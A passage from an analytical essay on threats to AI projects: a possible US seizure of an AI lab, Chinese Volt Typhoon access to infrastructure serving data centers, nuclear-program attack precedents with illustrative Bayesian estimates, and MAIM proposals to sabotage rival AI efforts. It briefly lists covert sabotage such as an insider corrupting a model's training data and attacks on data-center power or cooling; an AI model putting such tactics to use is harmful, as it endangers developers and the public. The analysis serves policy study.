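Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim because the company had not shown that he exceeded his constitutional authority. Her decision concerned an order to stop using a company's products, so it is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a president took over a laboratory.

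The dispute should raise the estimated chance of a seizure a little, since it showed that the government would threaten to compel a leading developer and punish it within days. But an administration with no interest in running a laboratory could have done the same things. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a seizure within five years was 2% before the dispute, and that the dispute was twice as likely under a government that would seize a laboratory in that time as under one that would not. The chance would then rise to about 4%. The dispute is much stronger evidence that the government will use contracts and procurement law against developers, because it has now done so and partly won.

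A seizure would be more tempting if one company had something the government badly needed and could not buy elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered first for defensive cybersecurity. Officials discussed working with the company on Mythos within weeks of calling it a national security risk, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. The government had little reason to seize a model that Anthropic was willing to share. More worrying signs would include a company's refusal to share such a model, a government demand for a copy of the model itself, or a bill in Congress to restore the power to requisition property.

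Legal limits might also protect a laboratory less well than they protected the steel companies. Truman returned the mills after he lost in court. But a government that controlled a laboratory for eight weeks could copy its models, and a judge who later ordered it to delete the copies would find it hard to check that it had.

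## Chinese access to American infrastructure networks

A foreign government with no legal power over an American AI company may still be able to cut off the electricity or cooling that the company's data centers need. American officials say that hackers working for the Chinese government, known as Volt Typhoon, have spent years inside the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies. No official account describes the group shutting anything down. Analysts therefore have evidence of part of China's capability but must infer how China intends to use it.

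### What investigators found

Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom first described the group in May 2023. Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted critical infrastructure in Guam, an American military outpost in the Pacific, according to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

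In February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies published a fuller account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It reported intrusions mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The hackers had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. Some victims were small organizations that served larger ones or important locations. The hackers spent ten months inside the network of the utility that supplies electricity and treats drinking water in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project. The report gives a figure of about 200 compromised American organizations, which it attributes to the FBI.

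In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of routers (The Conversation, *What is Volt Typhoon?*). But on October 28, 2026, researchers at the telecom company Lumen Technologies reported that the group was still breaking into American networks. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Lumen has notified hundreds of victims since late 2023, including government bodies, defense contractors, universities, IT firms, and water, energy and rail organizations. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the group had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

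These counts are a poor measure of how much damage China could do, and could greatly understate or overstate it. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that his findings were not a complete census. Victims that learn of an intrusion can also try to remove the hackers, so undiscovered access would matter most in a war. But hackers who have broken into a water company's office network cannot necessarily turn off the water. CISA described only one confirmed case in which the group had moved into a control system and was in a position to reach another, though in some other cases it had the means to get into such systems.

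### The assessments of 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) presents the American intelligence agencies' joint view of foreign threats. It describes Volt Typhoon as a campaign of pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime so that it could be disrupted later. It says that Beijing "could consider" aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure and military assets if it believed that a major conflict with Washington was imminent. These operations would aim to slow American decisions, cause panic and interfere with the movement of troops. The phrase "could consider" does not indicate how likely this is, and nothing Beijing did would prove the statement wrong.

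A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) did not name Volt Typhoon in its discussions of cyberattacks or China, but it stated that China and Russia were continuing their pre-positioning. It also predicted more firmly that if the United States intervened in a conflict between China and Taiwan, the country "probably would face significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector" from Chinese cyberattacks. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "probably" should mean a chance of 55 to 80%. The agencies gave no figure for the chance of such a conflict.

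*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) criticizes the assessment for hedging on specific cyber operations now under way and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. Other official warnings in 2026 were more specific about the hackers. *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in April, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named Volt Typhoon in a joint advisory on the networks that Chinese hackers use to hide.

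### Why the agencies inferred an intention to disrupt

In February 2024 the American agencies had "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They thought its choice of targets and its behavior did not fit ordinary spying. After getting into a network, the hackers did little except study it and renew their stolen passwords, sometimes returning to the same organization for years. Security companies had not seen them take other data. A small water utility also seems unlikely to hold secrets worth years of effort.

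The allied agencies were more cautious in their own assessments. The Canadian agency thought the direct threat to Canada's infrastructure was probably lower than that to American infrastructure, and the Australian and New Zealand agencies said only that their countries could be vulnerable to similar activity. The connection with Taiwan is partly an inference. American Security Project writes that CISA reported an explicit aim of causing disruption in a conflict over Taiwan, but the advisory's summary refers only to a major crisis or conflict with the United States.

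The choice of target can help an analyst judge whether a hacking campaign is only for spying or is also preparing for disruption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst initially considers the two equally likely, and that a campaign has a 30% chance of breaking into small water utilities if it is preparing for disruption but a 5% chance if it is only for spying. The likelihood ratio is 6, so by Bayes' theorem, finding the hackers in such a utility raises the probability that they are preparing for disruption from 50% to about 86%. Finding them at a defense contractor instead would leave the estimate at 50% if both kinds of campaign were equally likely to enter one.

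The October 2026 findings somewhat weaken the inference. Most of the targets were government bodies, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, all of which would interest an ordinary spy, according to a Nextgov report summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Lumen also listed "data exfiltration", meaning the removal of data, among the group's activities, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). If the data included more than passwords, this undercuts one of the reasons the agencies gave in 2024. Lumen still favors disruption as the explanation. It reads the group's heavy focus on Hawaii, California and Texas as preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. But a spy interested in American forces in the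 Pacific might well choose the same places.

The same access can serve both espionage and disruption. American officials told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that the group's targets are excellent for gathering intelligence and would also let an adversary cut off power or access to ports. The type of company that hackers enter doesn't establish their purpose either. In August 2026 American authorities exposed another Chinese group, QTFY, which had targeted utilities and telecom providers as well as federal agencies and hospitals. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes that operation as espionage.

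China again denied that it engages in offensive cyberespionage after another American warning about Volt Typhoon in March 2024. When the 2025 threat assessment appeared, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington said the United States had long "hyped up" the Chinese threat as an excuse to maintain its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. A government that had hacked American utilities would presumably deny it too, so the denial is almost no evidence either way.

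The evidence that China wants to be able to disrupt American infrastructure is fairly strong. It comes from years of observed behavior, and Microsoft reached a similar though less confident conclusion nine months before the advisory. But companies and agencies share much of their evidence, so their agreement should count for less than two independent judgments would. Outsiders also have to trust the agencies' account of what they saw in the victims' networks.

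### Why the access does not signal an imminent attack

Pre-positioning is better evidence of what a government would do in a crisis than of what it has already decided to do. A government that secretly keeps access to a power company's network probably wants to be able to use it, but may not have decided to, and may never do so.

The access is therefore very weak evidence that an attack is coming soon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China has such access before every attack on American infrastructure and in 95% of the 90-day periods without one. The likelihood ratio is 100 divided by 95, or 1.05. An analyst who had put the chance of an attack in the next 90 days at 1% should raise it to about 1.05% on learning of the access. The agencies' "high confidence" doesn't change this estimate, because it is about the purpose of the access and not the chance that China will use it this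 year.

A change in the hackers' behavior would be more informative. If a group that had been quiet for years suddenly became active in the control systems of many utilities during a crisis over Taiwan, the likelihood ratio could be high. But it is doubtful that anyone would notice in time. Horka says the group works hard to make its operations difficult to discover and trace. This effort suggests that China values the access, but it doesn't show whether the purpose is spying or sabotage, since both would require secrecy.

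China also has reasons to hold back in peacetime. Causing a blackout would prompt every American utility to search its networks, which could lose China much of the access it spent years acquiring. It might also provoke retaliation when, according to the 2026 assessment, Beijing wants stable economic relations with the United States. China would have less to lose and more to gain from using its access during a war.

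### Estimates that depend on a war over Taiwan

An analyst can estimate the chance of an attack on American infrastructure separately for war and for peace. In an invented example, China has a 4% chance of attacking or blockading Taiwan in the next year, and the United States has a 50% chance of intervening if it does, so the chance of a war between the two powers is 2%. In such a war, China has a 70% chance of using its access to disrupt American infrastructure, which is within the range that the intelligence agencies mean by "probably". Without a war, the chance is 0.2%.

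The overall chance is 2% × 70% plus 98% × 0.2%, or about 1.6%. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the small chance of war. The table shows how the total changes when the analyst revises one of the numbers.

| News | Chance of war | Chance of disruption in a war | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 70% | 1.6% |
| investigators find much more access | 2% | 90% | 2.0% |
| utilities remove much of the access | 2% | 35% | 0.9% |
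| a crisis over Taiwan makes war likelier | 6% | 70% | 4.4% |

As with Iran's threats against data centers in the Gulf, news that war is more likely raises the total far more than further evidence of what the attacker would do in a war. Removing the hackers is still worthwhile because it nearly halves the total in this example, and utilities cannot control whether there is a war.

The result also depends on the peacetime figure being very small. If it were 2% instead of 0.2%, the overall chance would be about 3.4%, and more than half of that would come from peacetime. China has had access for at least five years without a known disruption, which is reassuring, but that record can't by itself distinguish a yearly chance of 0.2% from one of 2%. An analyst who chooses the lower number relies mostly on the argument that China would have little to gain from a disruption in peacetime.

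Officials have said little that helps outsiders estimate the chance of war. An FBI official quoted in MeriTalk's *FBI Cyber Official Warns of Coming Threats From China* said Beijing was "sprinting" toward its goal of having a military by 2027 that could deter the United States from intervening over Taiwan. ODNI's 2026 assessment judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. These statements are compatible, since China could build that military without its leaders having decided to invade. China specialists quoted by The Washington Times (2026) called the judgment about 2027 faulty. Even if it is correct, a blockade or an accident at sea could start an unplanned war.

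According to the 2025 assessment, China might disrupt American infrastructure once it believed a conflict was imminent, in order to keep American forces away. The disruption might then come before fighting began near Taiwan, and a utility or data center owner might not at first recognize it as part of a war.

### Power, water and cooling for data centers

Volt Typhoon has entered several sectors that AI data centers depend on. The American Security Project lists power supply, cooling, water pumps and fire suppression among the systems an attacker could target. A medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons of water a year for cooling, and a larger one can use up to 5 million gallons a day. Most of the water systems that serve major data center clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff, much like some of Volt Typhoon's smaller known victims. If cooling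 fails, a data center may have to shut down, and its equipment can suffer permanent damage.

The think tank wants the government to make AI data centers a separate critical infrastructure sector, because no federal agency is responsible for studying the risks to them and leading the response to an attack. The government has paid the problem some attention. The 2024 advisory listed manipulating the heating and cooling in server rooms as one example of what the hackers could do with their access. On August 26, 2026, the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the power grid. The administration's cyber strategy also includes data centers among the infrastructure to be protected, according to Blaze Media's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column.

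These are warnings about what could happen. The published findings on Volt Typhoon list IT firms among the victims, but they include no case of the group entering an AI developer's data center or choosing a utility because it served one. A military planner trying to delay American forces heading to the Pacific would probably care more about ports, railways and telephone networks than about AI data centers. An AI data center might still lose power because it shared a grid with a military base. Many data centers have backup power and cooling, so a short failure outside the building might have little effect, and a longer one would not necessarily delay an AI project by much.

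The risk to the owner of one AI data center therefore also depends on how likely that data center would be to shut down if China disrupted American infrastructure. If that chance were 5%, an invented figure, multiplying it by the 1.6% above would give 0.08%, or about one chance in 1,250 over the year. The chance that at least one large AI data center in the country would shut down is much higher. If it were 40% in the event of such an attack, the yearly figure would be about 0.6%. During a war over Taiwan, with a 70% chance of disruption, the same assumptions would give 3.5% for the particular data center and 28% for at least one in the country.

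## Past attacks on nuclear programs

States have attacked nuclear programs to keep a rival from getting the bomb. Those attacks are the closest precedents for a preventive attack on an AI project, because none of the attacks described earlier clearly aimed to stop a rival from reaching a particular level of AI.

### Four attacks meant to delay a bomb

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel knew where the reactor was, because France had sold it openly and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had it under safeguards, but it was uncertain what Iraq meant to do with it. Iraq had good reason to expect an attack, though not at any particular time. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Iranian jets had already bombed the reactor in September 1980, causing minor damage.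 Israel had also approached Iran in 1977 about attacking Iraq's nuclear sites together.

The raid eliminated the reactor as a possible source of plutonium, and France refused to help Iraq's program any further. But Iraq then put much more effort into a secret program to enrich uranium, and scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb.

*Seeking the Bomb* describes a nearly complete reactor that Syria hid in the desert beneath a cube-shaped shell, with no visible sign that Syria would connect it to the electrical grid. American and Israeli intelligence concluded that its only purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought this would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, so Israel bombed the site itself in September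 2007. Syria bulldozed the ruins and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor. An outside analyst could hardly have forecast this attack, since almost nobody outside a few governments knew the reactor existed.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted it. The worm acted only when it found the particular equipment that Natanz used, so its makers must have known the plant in great detail. Iran had no warning and may at first have blamed faulty machines. The worm probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years.

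By June 2025, Iran's nuclear program was the most closely watched in the world. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, though American intelligence had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on June 13, and American bombers struck three nuclear sites on June 22. There were some warning signs, such as the withdrawal of staff from the American embassy in Baghdad, which began on June 11. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on June 15, and on June 19, about two days before the American strikes, the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack.

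An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed a delay of up to two years. Inspectors lost access to the enriched uranium and could not confirm where it was. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later.

### Attacks that leaders considered but did not carry out

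A base rate also needs the cases in which a state could have attacked but did not. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) therefore covers both the attacks made between 1941 and 2000 and those that governments seriously considered. It counts a case as serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official approved a strike that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

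The best-known case of restraint is the American decision not to attack China's program. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and his government considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs or using tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese sites. In 1963 American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but the Soviets were not interested. President Johnson's senior advisers concluded in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the following month. The Soviet Union also considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border crisis of 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons.

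India came closer to attacking. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. William Perry, the American defense secretary during the 1994 crisis over North Korea, later said he had been ready to risk a war. The United States and North Korea instead made a deal that ended the crisis for a time, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

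Outsiders knew little about most of these deliberations at the time. Much of the evidence came from archives and memoirs, so the dataset probably misses other cases in which governments, especially secretive ones, considered an attack. Dividing the number of attacks by the number of known cases of serious consideration therefore probably overestimates how often consideration leads to an attack.

### What made an attack more likely

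Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when the two had fought before, when the rival was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The result for past fighting was strong, with a coefficient almost three times its standard error. According to a record of replications of the study, a separate team reran the analysis from the original data in 2020 and obtained the same figure for past fighting. This rules out a mistake in the calculation, but cases in the data could still be misclassified.

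The study found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation held governments back. That is hard to reconcile with individual cases, since the United States, India and Bush all worried about such consequences. One possible explanation is that the study counted attacks together with cases in which governments seriously considered attacking. A leader who fears retaliation may still order an attack plan and then decide not to use it. Fear could therefore prevent many attacks but have little effect on the combined measure.

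Most attacks on nuclear programs came during wars already under way. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant several times in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The raids on Bushehr were part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy, so they are little evidence of a desire to stop a bomb, just as Ukraine's strikes on Yandex are little evidence of a desire to stop Russian AI. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, January 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor. Israel carried out both, against countries it had fought in several wars.

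They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran then openly attacked each other in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the following June. The forecast held for 13 years and failed only after one of its main reasons had stopped being true.

### A model of when to attack

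A state that wants to stop a rival's nuclear program usually has to decide when to act without knowing how far the program has progressed. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model this decision. In their model, two states bargain over something both want, such as influence over a region. One has nuclear weapons, and the other is trying to build them.

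In each period, say a year, the armed state either attacks or proposes how to divide whatever is in dispute. If the rival accepts, it can keep working on its program, which must pass through two stages, such as making the material for a bomb and then building one that works. Luck partly determines how long each stage takes. The armed state only sometimes learns which stage the program has reached.

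In an invented example, the dispute is worth 100 points a year. If the armed state attacks now, it can expect 80 points a year from then on, after allowing for the chance of defeat and the losses from fighting. If it waits, it can take all 100 points this year, because the rival is still weak. But once the rival has a bomb, the armed state will have to settle for 60 points a year. Waiting one year gains 20 points but risks losing 20 in every later year. If each year's points are worth 10% less than those of the year before, those later losses add up to 180 points today. The armed state should wait while the chance of a bomb within the year is below 20/180, or about 11%, and attack once it is higher.

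Now suppose the rival has a 30% chance each year of finishing the first stage and a 20% chance of finishing the second, and can finish both in the same year. The armed state waits while the program is in the first stage, because the chance of a bomb within a year is only 6%, but attacks at once if it knows the program is in the second stage, where the chance is 20%.

If the armed state learns nothing, it becomes more suspicious over time. Of 100 such programs, 70 would still be in the first stage after a year, 24 would be in the second and 6 would have produced a bomb. In the model, everyone would notice a bomb, for example because of a test, so a state that has noticed none can rule out those 6. Of the other 94 programs, 24 (26%) are in the second stage.

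| Years without news | Chance that the program is in the second stage | Chance of a bomb in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 42% | 12% |
| 3 | 54% | 14% |

After two years without news, the risk exceeds 11% and the armed state attacks, although there is still a 58% chance that the program is in the first stage. If it is, the attack is what Bas and Coe call a mistaken war. The armed state may wait somewhat longer if it expects better intelligence soon.

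The general formula appears in the appendix to Bas and Coe. If ε is the yearly chance of finishing the first stage and λ the yearly chance of finishing the second, the estimated chance that the program is in the second stage after *i* years without news is *S*/(1 + *S*), where

*S* = ε × [*r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁱ], with *r* = (1 − λ)/(1 − ε)

When the first stage is easier, the estimate rises toward 100%. When the second stage is easier, the estimate levels off, because a program that had reached that stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. For instance, if the chances of completing the first and second stages are 30% and 50%, the estimate never exceeds 43%.

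In the model, attacks therefore become more likely as the estimated time to a bomb shrinks, but luck strongly affects what happens in any one case. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), which contains an early version of the model, gives the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949 as an example of a program that succeeded before its rival expected it to. In other cases, a crisis builds until reassuring intelligence arrives, and then the process starts again. Better monitoring makes mistaken wars less likely, but it can make a bomb more likely, because the armed state relaxes each time it learns that the program is still in its first stage.

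### How well the model fits the record

Bas and Coe tested the prediction against past programs. They treated a program as nearing success if American intelligence thought it might produce a bomb within four years. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, across 219 cases, the chance of an attack was about 6% when success seemed near and 1.9% otherwise. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when success seemed near. The difference in attack rates is less certain than these percentages suggest, because even 6% of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks.

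The two peacetime raids that Fuhrmann and Kreps counted also fit the prediction badly. Bas and Coe classified both Iraq before the Osirak raid and Syria before 2007 as far from success, because neither country had finished its reactor. Coe's earlier version had cited both raids as attacks on programs that had reached the second stage.

Israel probably also struck early because bombing a working reactor can spread radioactive material. The best time to attack a reactor is therefore before it starts up, even if a bomb is still years away. So an analyst should estimate both when an attack would stop being practical and when the program would succeed.

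For years before the June 2025 attack on Iran, many analysts thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb within weeks, though building the weapon would have taken longer. An analyst who watched only this estimate would have expected an attack much too early. Attacking Iran became less dangerous in 2024, when Israel destroyed much of Iran's air defense and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. In the model, an attack also comes earlier when war would do less harm.

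The main model leaves out agreements. In later work, Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a program is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow, and that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success. The chance of a deal can therefore rise along with the chance of an attack, as happened in the North Korean crisis of 1994.

### Errors about how close a program was

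In the model, any news the armed state receives about the program's stage is true. Real intelligence has been less reliable, sometimes overstating a program's progress and sometimes understating it.

| Program | What American intelligence expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | a bomb most likely in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest | test on August 29, 1949 |
| China, 1964 | no test until after the end of the year | test on October 16, 1964 |
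| Iraq, 1990 | a bomb probably five to ten years away | inspectors found a program perhaps one to three years from a bomb |
| Iraq, 2002 | a revived program that could produce a bomb by 2007 to 2009 | no active program since 1991 |

On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than 20. Bombing could not reliably stop a program whose buildings the attacker did not know about.

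Analysts had missed so much in 1991 that they were probably quicker to believe the worst in 2002. Much of their evidence was old, because UN inspectors had been out of Iraq from 1998 until late 2002, and some of the new evidence was wrong. American analysts thought aluminum tubes that Iraq wanted for rockets were centrifuge parts. The 2003 invasion resembles the model's mistaken wars, except that the attackers acted partly on false evidence rather than on silence alone.

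### Limits of the comparison with AI

All these errors concerned a technology that is fairly easy to measure. A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors who are allowed into a plant can weigh it. Days before the war, the IAEA could give the size of Iran's stockpile in kilograms. AI developers have no comparable material for inspectors to weigh, and it is much less clear what level of AI capability would be equivalent to a bomb.

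A trained AI model is easier to move than a reactor. Israel set back Syria's program by destroying one building, but a company can keep copies of its model in several countries. Bombing the company's largest data center would slow the training of its next model but might leave the current one untouched. Iran's spread-out nuclear program is a better comparison than Syria's, and it is much less certain how long bombing delayed it.

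The attackers were also much stronger than their targets. Israel and the United States could strike Iraq, Syria and Iran without risking nuclear retaliation because none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. An American AI laboratory would be an unprecedented target because the United States is both nuclear-armed and a democracy, and a Chinese laboratory would be in a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which holds that the threat of sabotage will deter bids for dominance through AI, draws on nuclear deterrence between states that already have nuclear weapons.

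No nuclear-armed great power has ever bombed another great power's nuclear program. The Soviet program from 1945 to 1949 and the Chinese one from about 1955 to 1964 gave a nuclear-armed rival the clearest reasons to try. With zero attacks on two programs, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 25% chance of an attack on the next one. Applying the rule to the 13 years instead gives about 7% a year, or 46% over a nine-year program. The estimates differ this much because there is so little evidence. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about an even chance of 13 years without an attack.

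## Proposals to stop a rival's AI project by force

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicting that great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating them through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discussed what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first. Some news sites reported that he wanted to bomb Chinese data centers.

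### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the premise that a rival with sole possession of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. It might even find a way to stop a nuclear attack, so other states could no longer deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a promise of peaceful use would not help, because an American promise, for instance, would not reassure Russia.

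A small lead might be enough to produce this result. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an "intelligence recursion", a stage at which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. A country that reached this stage a few months early might do years of research in that time. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, doubt that one state could pull so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this gap could widen very quickly, and that no state can base its security on the hope that automated research will achieve little.

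Recursive self-improvement would also worry countries that have no quarrel with the developer. If AI systems design their successors with little supervision, people may lose control of them, which would endanger the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of escalating responses. A state might begin with covert sabotage, such as recruiting an insider to corrupt a model's training data. It could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then to missile or bomb attacks, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarizes this as a prediction that countries would hack foreign AI data centers or even strike the computing hardware and energy supplies needed for training. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether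 stronger measures are necessary.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Most of the evidence for this concerns capability. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. China's access to American utilities is also evidence of capability, but none of this shows that either government has decided to stop the other's AI projects.

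*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, discusses why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. States may have kept their sabotage secret, or they may not think any project is close enough to be worth attacking. To use invented numbers, an analyst might initially give the claim a 50% chance of being true, with a 20% chance that someone would have exposed sabotage by now if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Since nobody has, the estimate falls to about 45%. The absence of known sabotage is only mild evidence against the claim, but it will be stronger evidence if AI comes close to doing its own research and still nobody finds any.

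### What Stokes proposed

Stokes wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He supposes, but does not predict, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices the two countries would face when both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both have it.

His reasoning gives a government less cause to attack than MAIM does. He thinks AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might cost too much or fail. He is also writing about AGI rather than superintelligence, the subject of MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard "AGI" as too vague to serve as a threshold for sabotage.

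Only one of his nine recommendations concerns intervening against a Chinese project. He wants the government to hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". His other recommendations include creating diplomatic channels with China, tracking progress toward AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

Stokes says in the report that the country that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltrating or hacking a facility, and he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He calls bombing the "final option", with the greatest risk of escalation. He considers it in case China has AGI first or is close to it, perhaps after a surprise breakthrough, and he includes preventive strikes before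 China has finished. American agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

Stokes therefore asked the government to study whether and when such strikes would make sense, but did not call for any. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents this as a call to bomb them. Wilkins's headline is more accurate. But both articles report that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, which his own summary contradicts.

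The difference matters to a forecaster because armed forces plan for far more wars than they fight. An exercise could make an attack more likely by convincing leaders that a strike would be easy, or less likely by showing them how badly it might go.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A threat to bomb a data center in a nuclear-armed country may not be believable. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike Chinese data centers over what they might do in the future. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American research organization RAND warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack a rival's project too early.

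Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They want governments to agree on steps of escalation, discuss red lines and eventually inspect each other's projects, so that states are less likely to attack out of panic. This is a reasonable answer to critics who blame MAIM for the danger, but a weaker one to those who doubt the threat is credible, because a leader who expects a strike to start a nuclear war may never order one. American leaders considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but let China build a bomb.

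The RAND researchers also called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, so its rivals would be acting in self-defense. They expect opinion to shift as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A government's threats would be more credible if it believed it was acting in self-defense. But the country whose data center it bombed would probably consider the attack unprovoked and retaliate accordingly.

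CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues for American restraint. It holds that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure and the world will have several centers of power. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. This is the main disagreement, and probably nobody can settle it in advance. An analyst forecasting an attack needs to know which view a country's leaders hold, even if that view is wrong.

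Wildeford, Delaney and MIRI researcher David Abecassis suspect that governments may lack the foresight to consider drastic measures. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt a rival's technology. That is a good reason to expect governments to have the means ready, but it is weaker evidence that a president would use them.

### Why a credible threat might still fail

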